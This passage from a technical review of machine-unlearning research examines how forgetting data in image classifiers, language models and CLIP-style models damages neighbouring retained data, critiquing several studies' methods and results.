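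Random labelling did more damage overall but spread it more widely, and it matched retraining on unseen couches. The tables cover only the partly deleted class. Plots for the full retain and test sets also show the largest deviations at high similarity, but those bins may consist largely of couches, so the plots don't show how much unlearning affected chairs or beds.

### Why damage grows with similarity

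Dolgova and Stich explain the pattern with linear models, which predict by taking the dot product of an example's features with a weight vector. Each step of gradient ascent adds a multiple of the forgotten example's features, x_f, to the weights. The prediction for a retained example with features x_q therefore changes in proportion to x_q·x_f. In linear regression, its expected squared error exceeds the retrained model's by

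(x_q·x_f)² c σ²,

plus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. Here σ² is the noise in the data, and c depends on the forgotten example and on the number and size of the steps, but not on x_q. If all feature vectors have the same length, an example with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the forgotten one suffers nine times as much as one with 0.3.

Random labels have a similar effect in logistic regression. If the forget set has several examples, the effect depends on the part of x_q that some combination of their features can reproduce.

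Fine-tuning on the retain set repairs only some of this damage. In the linear model, it can restore the retrained model's scores on every retained training example, yet leave errors on unseen examples that share features with the forget set. High accuracy on retained training images is therefore weak evidence that the model classifies similar unseen images correctly. Dolgova and Stich trace the remaining errors to a "target mismatch", meaning that random labels train the model to make predictions on the forget set that a retrained model wouldn't make.

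### Labels from a local teacher

To fix this, they replace the random labels with an estimate of the retrained model's predictions. They train a small network, a ResNet-8, on the 1,000 retained images closest to the forget set. This "local teacher" predicts class probabilities for each forgotten image. They keep the three highest, rescale them to sum to one, and train the original model on these soft labels together with the correctly labelled retain set. The procedure took 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining.

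With half the couches removed, the model recognised 53.4% of the forgotten ones, against 47.4% after retraining and 67% to 79% with the six other methods. It still recognised nearly all the remaining training couches, but on unseen couches it was 6.6 points less accurate than the retrained model. Dolgova and Stich repeated the experiment with five other classes and found a shortfall in each, from 4.6 to 12.9 points. AMUN, a method based on adversarial examples, came closer to the retrained model's accuracy on unseen images for all six classes. The local teacher beats AMUN for every class except apples in the paper's combined score for the affected class, which also counts forgotten and retained training images.

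The teacher has to learn from nearby images. A teacher trained on 1,000 random retained images recognised 0.3% of the forgotten couches, compared with 47.9% for the local teacher. But a random sample of that size contains only about five couches, so this comparison mainly shows that a teacher needs examples of the class. A teacher that used the original model's frozen embeddings had the opposite problem and recognised 98.5% of the forgotten couches. The original encoder had already trained on those images and embedded them close to the other couches.

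### Neighbours that fine-tuning repairs

Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues looked for damage to individual neighbours of the forgotten images. For each of the 5,000 forgotten images, they found the retained image of the same class with the most similar embedding in the original ResNet-18. Removing duplicates left 4,575 neighbours.

The baseline scores each weight by multiplying its value by its gradient on the forget set. It selects the neurons with the highest scores until they contain 30% of the network's weights, resets those weights to random values and fine-tunes only them on the retain set. The new version subtracts a similar score for the retain set to avoid neurons that also matter for retained images.

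The baseline was 0.31 points less accurate than the retrained model on the neighbours, and the new version 0.04 points. That is a difference of about 12 images, and the paper reports no variation between runs. The gap to the retrained model shrank more on test images, from 2.58 to 0.64 points.

Surprisingly, the baseline did less damage to the neighbours than to the retain set as a whole, where it lost 0.49 points. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the neighbours recover easily because they come from dense parts of their clusters. Dolgova and Stich's analysis suggests that fine-tuning also repairs the neighbours directly because they are all training images, so the remaining damage would more likely appear on unseen images close to the forget set. Choosing neighbours only from the same class also leaves out images such as an automobile that resembles a forgotten truck.

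### Forgetting first and repairing the neighbours afterwards

Cheng, Li and colleagues (*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, 2026) report accuracy separately for "adjacent" and "remote" retained data. They trained a ResNet-18 to sort CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad categories, such as fish, and then unlearned the aquarium fish class. The four other fish classes are adjacent, and the 95 classes in other categories are remote. The table gives accuracy on test images.

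| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Remote classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.00% | 80.00% | 85.33% |
| Fine-tuning | 62.33% | 77.83% | 83.89% |
| SalUn | 3.00% | 34.90% | 71.78% |
| DELETE | 0.67% | 2.83% | 82.09% |
| Two-phase method | 2.33% | 78.17% | 81.10% |

DELETE almost stopped recognising fish, but its average accuracy over all 99 retained classes fell only from 85.1% to 78.9%. By that measure it looks better than SalUn, at 70.3%. The difference between adjacent and remote images was even larger in a test on face photographs, where DELETE's accuracy fell from 89.93% to zero on the adjacent images and rose by three points on the remote ones.

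The two-phase method that Cheng and colleagues propose begins by raising the loss on the forget set, L_f, while holding the loss on remote data, L_rem, at its original value L₀. It minimises

−L_f + λ(L_rem − L₀) + (μ/2)(L_rem − L₀)².

After each update, λ grows by μ(L_rem − L₀), so the penalty becomes stricter while the remote loss exceeds L₀. This phase leaves out the adjacent data because its gradients conflict with those of the forget set.

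The other phase repairs the adjacent classes. It computes the gradient of their loss and removes the parts that lie along the gradients of the forget loss and the remote loss. To a first approximation, a small step then changes neither of those losses. But the average forget loss can stay constant while the model starts to recognise individual forgotten images again. For example, if the losses of two forgotten images go from 5 and 5 to 0.1 and 9.9, the average is still 5, but the model now recognises the first image.

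Cheng and colleagues therefore also penalise changes in the distribution of losses. They sort the losses from before and after the repair, pair them by rank and take the root mean square of the differences. The result, called the Wasserstein-2 distance, is 4.9 in the example. Without this penalty, accuracy on the other fish reached 87.00%, but the model again labelled 14.33% of the aquarium fish as fish. With it, the model forgot more, labelling only 2.33% of the aquarium fish as fish, but accuracy on the other fish was about nine points lower, at 78.17%.

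Cheng and colleagues aim for the lowest possible forget accuracy rather than agreement with a retrained model. A model trained on the other four kinds of fish would probably still label many aquarium fish as fish, so some of the conflict with the neighbours comes from this choice of goal. The method also requires the developer to specify in advance which retained data is adjacent.

### Measuring drift class by class

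Accuracy can stay the same while a class moves in the embedding space. Pathak and Das (2026), in *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning*, measured distances between class centres before and after a ResNet-18 forgot the airplanes in CIFAR-10. Their method first smooths each embedding by combining it with those of its nearest neighbours, then finds the direction of the forgotten class's mean, g. For a forgotten embedding z, the loss is

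(z·g)²,

which turns z until it is at right angles to g. Cross-entropy protects the retained classes. This is the closest of the four studies to metric learning, since the loss is the squared distance from z to its projection, but it doesn't move airplanes towards any particular class.

The distance from the airplane centre to the ship centre grew by 24.2%, compared with 9% to 11% for automobiles and trucks and about 4% to 11% for the animals. Pathak and Das take this as a sign that ships moved the most. But the method moves airplanes on purpose, and that alone could have increased the distance even if the ships stayed where they were. Without a retrained model to compare against, it is also unclear which changes are damage.

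A better test of drift would leave out the airplane centre and compare each of the 36 distances between the nine retained classes with the same distance in several retrained models. This would show, for example, whether ships had moved closer to automobiles.

### Losses that target the nearest wrong class

Dolgova and Stich's argument extends to losses on embeddings if we treat the last layer of the encoder as linear. Suppose the loss on a forgotten image moves its embedding by Δz_f. The same weight change moves the embedding of a retained image by

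Δz_q = (x_q·x_f / ‖x_f‖²) Δz_f,

where x_q and x_f are now the inputs to that layer. The retained image moves in the same direction as the forgotten one, and the more similar the two are, the further it moves. This holds for any loss on the forgotten embedding, though cross-entropy and CU's direct push on retained embeddings add further movement.

When DUCK forgets trucks, it moves most of them towards the automobiles. According to the formula, the automobiles move in the same direction, away from the trucks, which probably does them little harm. But a ship that shares features with trucks also moves towards the automobiles. The class most at risk may therefore be another neighbour of the forgotten class rather than the one that receives its images. Target mismatch should be fairly small, because the retrained model also labels most forgotten trucks as automobiles.

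Forgetting part of a class is riskier than forgetting all of it. DUCK, SCAR and CU would push every removed couch image out of its class until training stops, and the embeddings of the remaining couch images would shift most. Stopping rules based on overall test accuracy don't solve this. In Dolgova and Stich's experiments, overall test accuracy was about 72%, but the retrained model recognised 47% of the removed couches and 86% of the removed roads. A rule that stops when accuracy on the removed images falls to 72% would therefore forget too little about the couches and too much about the roads.

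None of the four studies tested these predictions, and the averages in other work can't show whether they hold. In the ImageNet test that removed bird-like classes, DUCK's average accuracy on the 900 retained classes was 3.4 points below the retrained model's. That could mean a loss of 3.4 points in every class, or of 50 points in about 60 classes and none in the rest.

DUCK could borrow some of the remedies. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) finds that retained examples closer to the forget set degrade more in language models too, and it samples those examples more often during training. DUCK could do the same with its retained batches without changing its loss. It could also use a local teacher to decide which forgotten images should leave their class.

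## Language models and image-text models

CU, DUCK and SCAR all rely on class labels, because each moves the embedding of a forgotten truck image out of the truck class and towards another. A language model that generates text has no such classes, so there is no nearest wrong class towards which to move a forgotten text, such as a novelist's biography.

CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, maps images and sentences to embeddings in one shared space. People use these embeddings directly, for example to find photographs that match a typed description. CLIP has no fixed classifier head, so an unlearning method can't suppress a class by changing only the head. Any drift in the embeddings of retained data can also change the search results.

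### Mixing forgotten words into other classes

He, Sarwar and colleagues (2025) keep the labels in *Deep Contrastive Unlearning for Language Models*. Their method, DeepCUT, is for language models fine-tuned to classify text. They test it on named entity recognition, in which the model labels each word of a sentence as, say, a person, a place or neither.

For a forgotten example with embedding z_f, the loss is

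L(z_f) = −(1/|N|) Σ_i log [ exp(z_i·z_f/τ) / ( exp(z_i·z_f/τ) + Σ_j exp(z_j·z_f/τ) ) ],

where i runs over the set N of examples from other classes and j over examples of the same class. Cross-entropy on the retained sentences protects the rest.

This is CU's mixing loss with one extra term in the denominator, which keeps the loss above zero. The extra term also makes the pull towards each example i fade once the forgotten word is more similar to that example than to its own class. Suppose the temperature is 0.1, which usually worked best, and a forgotten word has a similarity of 0.5 to a word from another class and 0.2 to the only word from its own. The pull towards the other-class word is then about 5% of its strength in CU.

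DeepCUT passes each sentence through a dropout layer twice, so that every word has at least one other example of its class in the batch. Dropout switches off random coordinates, so the two passes give slightly different embeddings of the same word. The paper doesn't specify whether a forgotten word's second embedding counts as a same-class example. If it does, the loss probably acts mostly to push the word's two embeddings apart.

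He and colleagues used two datasets of social media posts (WNUT16 and WNUT17) and two of scientific text (NCBI-Disease and ChEMU), and removed a random 1% or 10% of the training sentences. The table gives F-scores, which combine the share of entities the model finds with the share of its answers that are correct. Reverse gradient is a form of gradient ascent.

| Data removed | Test set: retrained | DeepCUT | Forget set: retrained | Reverse gradient | DeepCUT |
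|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNUT16, 1% | 50.28 | 49.99 | 54.55 | 42.42 | 32.25 |
| WNUT16, 10% | 50.87 | 48.38 | 58.26 | 65.47 | 56.46 |
| WNUT17, 1% | 53.57 | 51.80 | 54.54 | 69.57 | 48.45 |
| WNUT17, 10% | 52.29 | 50.12 | 74.20 | 69.79 | 65.35 |
| NCBI-Disease, 1% | 86.54 | 86.47 | 87.84 | 82.10 | 79.14 |
| NCBI-Disease, 10% | 83.48 | 82.45 | 84.16 | 85.73 | 81.49 |
| ChEMU, 1% | 95.53 | 95.04 | 95.83 | 93.96 | 82.26 |
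| ChEMU, 10% | 95.61 | 94.95 | 96.67 | 89.72 | 88.49 |

DeepCUT had the lowest forget score in every row, which He and colleagues count as the best result. It was also the fastest method they tried, and it lowered the test-set score by at most 2.5 points. Fine-tuning on the retained sentences caused almost no forgetting, with forget scores between 92 and 100.

But this is sample unlearning, where the target is the retrained model's score. DeepCUT scored below that target in all eight rows, and reverse gradient came closer to it in six. The largest DeepCUT gap was 22 points, but its exact size is unreliable because the forget set had only about 24 sentences.

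CU's stopping rule wouldn't reliably prevent this. With 10% of WNUT17 removed, the retrained model scored 74.20 on the forgotten sentences and 52.29 on the test set, presumably because the test sentences are harder. A rule that stops only when the two scores meet would push the score on the forgotten sentences about 20 points below the retrained model's.

### Pushing forgotten text away from the rest

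*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) adds a loss called CLReg, which uses no labels, to existing unlearning methods for large language models. Most of these methods act on the model's output, making the forgotten text less probable. CLReg acts on the embedding of a whole passage, which is the average of the vectors that one of the model's layers produces for the passage's words.

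Suppose the model has to forget a question and answer about a novelist. Another language model paraphrases the question in advance, and the paraphrase is the positive. Dropout makes the two embeddings differ a little more. Without paraphrases, the positive is the same passage with different dropout. The negatives are 32 retained texts. As in WSS-CL, the loss keeps a forgotten item close to its positive and pushes it away from all retained data.

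For one positive and one negative, the loss is

−2τ log σ( (s⁺ − s⁻)/τ ),

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the cosine similarities of the forgotten text to its paraphrase and to the retained text, and σ is the sigmoid function. The form comes from direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model to prefer one answer to another. Here the paraphrase has to beat each retained text. Similar texts count for more. With a temperature of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.9 to the paraphrase, a retained text at 0.6 repels the forgotten one about three times as strongly as one at −0.1. In some experiments, Tang and Khanna use the ordinary contrastive loss instead.

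The total loss adds CLReg, multiplied by a weight λ, to the forget and retain losses of the existing method. The main experiments set λ to 1.

Tang and Khanna apply CLReg to the last layer because earlier research located factual knowledge in the later layers. Their test supports this choice only weakly. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the combined score for forgetting and usefulness was 0.813 at the last layer and between 0.762 and 0.803 at four earlier positions. The lowest of those four scores came from the position closest to the last layer, so the results don't get steadily worse towards the earlier layers.

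### The argument for separation

Tang and Khanna offer a short mathematical argument as motivation for the design, not as a guarantee. In one update, the embedding a of a forgotten text moves in the direction p − n, where p is the embedding of its paraphrase and n that of a retained text. Since all embeddings have length one, n·(p − n) = n·p − 1, which is negative unless p and n coincide. The update therefore lowers the dot product of a and n. Averaged over all pairs, the similarity between forgotten and retained texts falls, and any measure of separation that depends only on this average rises.

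With several negatives, the embedding moves away from their weighted mean n̄. Its similarity to n̄ falls only if

cos(p, n̄) < ‖n̄‖.

Tang and Khanna checked this condition during training, and it held for 94% of the updates.

The argument assumes that only a moves, although all texts share the same weights. It also omits rescaling the new embedding to length one, so a lower dot product need not mean a lower cosine similarity. For example, put the forgotten text's embedding a at 0 degrees on the unit circle, the retained text's embedding n at 40 and the paraphrase's embedding p at 60. Adding 0.1(p − n) to a lowers its dot product with n from 0.766 to 0.760 but raises the cosine similarity to 0.781, because n lies between a and p, and turning a towards p also turns it towards n. This is probably rare when paraphrases have nearly the same embeddings as the originals.

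The result also doesn't cover the three separation measures that Tang and Khanna report, because each measure depends on the spread of embeddings within the two groups as well as the average similarity between the groups. Their evidence for separation is therefore experimental.

### Forgetting, usefulness and recovery

Tang and Khanna added CLReg to five existing methods and tested them on the benchmarks TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. TOFU contains questions and answers about 200 invented authors. In MUSE-Books, the model has to forget the Harry Potter novels but keep articles from a fan wiki about them, and in MUSE-News it has to forget some BBC articles and keep others. WMDP tests for hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks.

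The table shows the results for SimNPO, the method that scored best with CLReg. The forget score measures how far the model has moved from the original towards the retrained one, and any overshoot scores 1. WMDP has no retrained model, so the score uses random guessing instead. Utility measures performance on retained or general knowledge, and the measure differs between benchmarks. "Leak" is the percentage difference between a membership attack's AUC on the unlearned model and on the retrained one. A negative leak means the model still responds to the forgotten text as it does to training data, and a positive one means unlearning has overshot the retrained model.

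| Benchmark | Forget score: SimNPO | With CLReg | Utility: SimNPO | With CLReg | Leak: SimNPO | With CLReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 8B model | 0.911 | 0.972 | 0.673 | 0.698 | −48.7 | +55.0 |
| TOFU, 3B model | 0.858 | 0.962 | 0.610 | 0.665 | −62.0 | −3.7 |
| MUSE-Books | 0.942 | 1.000 | 0.609 | 0.599 | −30.7 | −21.1 |
| MUSE-News | 0.446 | 0.877 | 0.478 | 0.424 | −90.6 | +88.7 |
| WMDP (cyber) | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.526 | 0.522 | – | – |

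The combined score, the harmonic mean of forget score and utility, rose for all five methods on all five benchmarks. Some gains were tiny, such as the rise from 0.507 to 0.511 for one method on MUSE-News. Gains that small mean little, because Tang and Khanna chose among twenty combinations of CLReg settings for most of these comparisons. The gain for SimNPO on the 3B model is solid, because it averaged 0.100 over three training runs and hardly varied between them.

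CLReg also helps when it runs before the unlearning method rather than alongside it. Tang and Khanna trained the 3B model for five epochs with only CLReg and the retain loss, then ran plain SimNPO for ten. The combined score was 0.771, compared with 0.734 for fifteen epochs of SimNPO. This suggests separated embeddings make later unlearning easier.

A relearning attack tested whether the forgotten content could come back by fine-tuning the unlearned models on 40 of the 400 forgotten TOFU examples. After 32 steps, the SimNPO model had regained 53% of the lost probability on the forgotten answers. CLReg reduced average recovery during the attack, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (full), from 0.33 to 0.23 for SimNPO and from 0.38 to 0.13 for GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set. It didn't help NPO, a method related to SimNPO, which already resisted the attack.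 By 64 steps, however, the recovery curves with and without CLReg had converged. CLReg slows relearning, but enough of the knowledge remains for a small sample to restore it.

### Blending in or standing apart

DeepCUT moves a forgotten word in among words of other classes, which may disturb those classes. CLReg instead isolates forgotten text, and the resulting cluster could reveal what the developer wanted to remove.

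He et al. didn't measure the risk to other classes. Their F-scores pool all entity types, so a rare type could get much worse without noticeably changing the total. They also report no measurements of the embeddings, so we don't know whether the forgotten words end up among other classes.

Tang and Khanna measure separation and count it as a success. Their entanglement score divides the spread within the forgotten and retained groups by the distance between them. CLReg lowered this score from 92.2 to 11.1 for SimNPO on MUSE-News. They don't report a score for the retrained model, so their results don't show how much separation is normal. In TOFU, the same language model generated both the forgotten and the retained fictional authors, so a model that had never trained on the forgotten ones would probably embed questions about both groups similarly. A separate cluster for the forgotten authors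 would then differ from what retraining produces.

The model's outputs give some evidence that CLReg can make forgotten text identifiable. Adding CLReg to GradDiff on MUSE-News changed the leak from −87.8 to +99.7. If the attack does no better than chance on the retrained model (an AUC of about 0.5), a leak of +99.7 means an AUC of almost 1. The attack could then identify nearly every forgotten article, because the model assigns it a lower probability than articles it was not trained on. GradDiff alone also left the articles identifiable, but as training data.

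A model's answers can also reveal that it has unlearned something, since a retrained model would more likely make up a plausible answer than produce gibberish. When Tang and Khanna asked the 3B model about the forgotten authors, a gibberish classifier gave its answers an average 87% probability of being clean text after plain SimNPO and 59% with CLReg. The most frequent four-token phrase made up an average of 6% of an answer after plain SimNPO and 47% with CLReg.

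Lowering λ to 0.3 fixed most of this. The answers became as coherent as without CLReg, and the model resisted relearning slightly better than at λ = 1. But the lower weight failed under repeated unlearning. After four consecutive requests on MUSE-News, the score for retained knowledge had dropped from 0.473 to 0.061 at λ = 0.3, but only from 0.423 to 0.410 at λ = 1.

MUSE-Books gives a rough idea of the harm to neighbours, because its retained articles are about the same characters as the forgotten novels. CLReg raised the score on these articles for two of the five methods and lowered it for three. The largest drop, from 0.631 to 0.573, was with UnDIAL, a distillation method.

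### Removing a class from CLIP

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. The standard contrastive loss, with other captions as negatives, trains them to give a photograph and its caption similar embeddings. To classify a photograph, one compares its embedding with those of sentences such as "a picture of a dog" and picks the closest. These sentences replace the weight vectors of a classification head, so anyone can add a class by writing a new sentence.

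Lee and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on CIFAR-100 to 82.3% accuracy, then used CU to remove one class. Accuracy fell to zero on that class and was 76.20% on the remaining classes, about six points below the overall accuracy before unlearning. With gradient ascent, accuracy on the remaining classes was only 12.42%. With fine-tuning on the retain set, it was 79.87%, but the model still recognised 68.32% of test images from the removed class.

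A six-point loss is substantial for removing one class out of a hundred, although Lee and colleagues call it small. On the same dataset, DUCK and fine-tuning stayed within a point of the retrained ResNet-18.

Fine-tuning removes a class almost completely from a ResNet, so it probably fails here because CLIP was first trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web. A CLIP model fine-tuned only on the other 99 classes might still recognise the missing one. If so, zero accuracy on that class would mean that unlearning had removed more than the CIFAR-100 training added, and judging this result would require a comparison with such a model. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 also doesn't show whether CLIP still matches other photographs with the right descriptions.

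### Breaking the link between image and caption

CLIP's original training data has captions but no classes, so methods such as random labelling don't carry over directly. One could give each photograph to be forgotten a random new caption, but *Unlearning the Noisy Correspondence Makes CLIP More Robust* (2025) warns that this would give the model an ambiguous direction and corrupt the structure of the embedding space, much as random labels did on ImageNet.

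Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment Calibration*, designed a loss for image-caption pairs. For a forgotten image x with caption t, it is

L = −α E[s(x, t′)] + β E[s(x, t)] + γ E[ log E_y exp s(x, y) ],

where E denotes an average, s is the cosine similarity divided by the temperature, t′ is the caption of another forgotten image, and y runs over captions from the whole training set. (The full version treats captions the same way as images.) The β term pushes the image away from its own caption, and the α term pulls it towards the captions of other forgotten images. The γ term comes from the ordinary contrastive loss and keeps the image from becoming too similar to captions in general. The ordinary loss on retained pairs protects everything else.

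The α term is partly meant to make unlearning visible. Wang and colleagues point out that the owner of a few images can hardly tell whether a company has unlearned them. When they retrained an image encoder from scratch without 4,500 images, the similarity between two altered copies of a removed image was on average 0.025 lower than in the original encoder. The standard deviation was 0.081, so an owner can learn very little from the change in any single image. The α term produces a clearer change because it makes forgotten images more similar to each other. In an example with eight images, 27 of the 28 pairwise similarities rose by 0.02 to 0.09, and the other fell by 0.06.

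By design, this leaves a mark that retraining wouldn't. Yet the term also brought the image encoder closer to the retrained one on the usual accuracy and membership measures. With a random 10% of CIFAR-10 removed, the average gap from the retrained encoder was 0.92 points with the term and 1.25 without it.

Wang and colleagues trained CLIP, an image-text model, on MS-COCO, a dataset of about 120,000 photographs with five captions each, and removed a random 10% of the pairs. The table gives the average cosine similarity between images and their own captions, multiplied by 100.

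| Model | Retained pairs | Forgotten pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.09 | 62.08 |
| Retrained | 62.47 | 49.84 |
| Fine-tuning | 58.67 | 54.75 |
| Gradient ascent plus retain loss | 58.57 | 49.19 |
| Alignment Calibration | 60.75 | 51.23 |

Alignment Calibration came closest to retraining overall and did less harm to the retained pairs than fine-tuning. These averages don't measure search quality, because the ranking of results would stay the same if an image's similarity to every caption fell by the same amount. *CLIPErase* (2024) tests search directly. After it removed a single concept such as apples or bicycles from CLIP, retrieval accuracy was zero for that concept and about 91% for the rest.

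### The same loss in hyperbolic space

*Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Pujol Vidal, Nasrollahi and colleagues, 2025) adapts Alignment Calibration to MERU, a relative of CLIP whose embeddings lie in hyperbolic space. Hyperbolic space suits hierarchies because its volume grows exponentially with distance from the origin. General terms such as "animal" can stay near the origin, while the many specific things they cover spread out further away.

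The hyperbolic version replaces cosine similarity with negative distance. It also adds a term that moves a forgotten image towards the edge of the region its caption covers, and another that pulls forgotten images and captions towards the origin.

The β term can lower a cosine similarity only to −1, but hyperbolic distance has no upper limit, so with it the term can keep pushing a forgotten image and its caption apart. This may explain why the hyperbolic version forgets more thoroughly and also does more damage. Pujol Vidal and colleagues had to cap the size of the updates to stop the β term from making them explode.

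They removed dogs from both models, using about 512,000 image-caption pairs from dog forums on Reddit. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on Oxford-IIIT Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds.

| Model | CIFAR-10, other classes | CIFAR-10, dogs | Pets, cats | Pets, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original | 59.4% | 66.4% | 74.6% | 73.2% |
| CLIP, Alignment Calibration | 58.7% | 21.2% | 74.9% | 31.5% |
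| MERU, original | 38.1% | 94.6% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| MERU, fine-tuned on all data | 56.4% | 73.0% | 75.2% | 65.9% |
| MERU, hyperbolic version | 54.0% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 10.8% |

CLIP kept its accuracy on cats but still recognised many dogs, including 83.1% of those in STL-10, another set of photographs. MERU forgot far more, but its accuracy on cats fell by six points from the original model and by nine from the fine-tuned one. Its accuracy on horses also fell. The original MERU often mistook horses for dogs, so Pujol Vidal and colleagues suspect that unlearning treated them as dogs. These drops are direct evidence of harm to neighbouring concepts, though they come from a single training run.

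Pujol Vidal and colleagues also conclude that the hyperbolic version works better for removing several concepts at once. Their figures for removing two and four concepts are identical to the decimal on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 for both methods. One set must be a copy, so the table contains less evidence for this conclusion than it appears to.

Neither version removed dogs from the image embeddings. After unlearning, a linear probe on the image encoder still recognised about 85% of the CIFAR-10 dogs in both models. The loss had mostly cut the link between pictures of dogs and the word "dog". A search with a photograph of a dog instead of text would probably still find other pictures of dogs.
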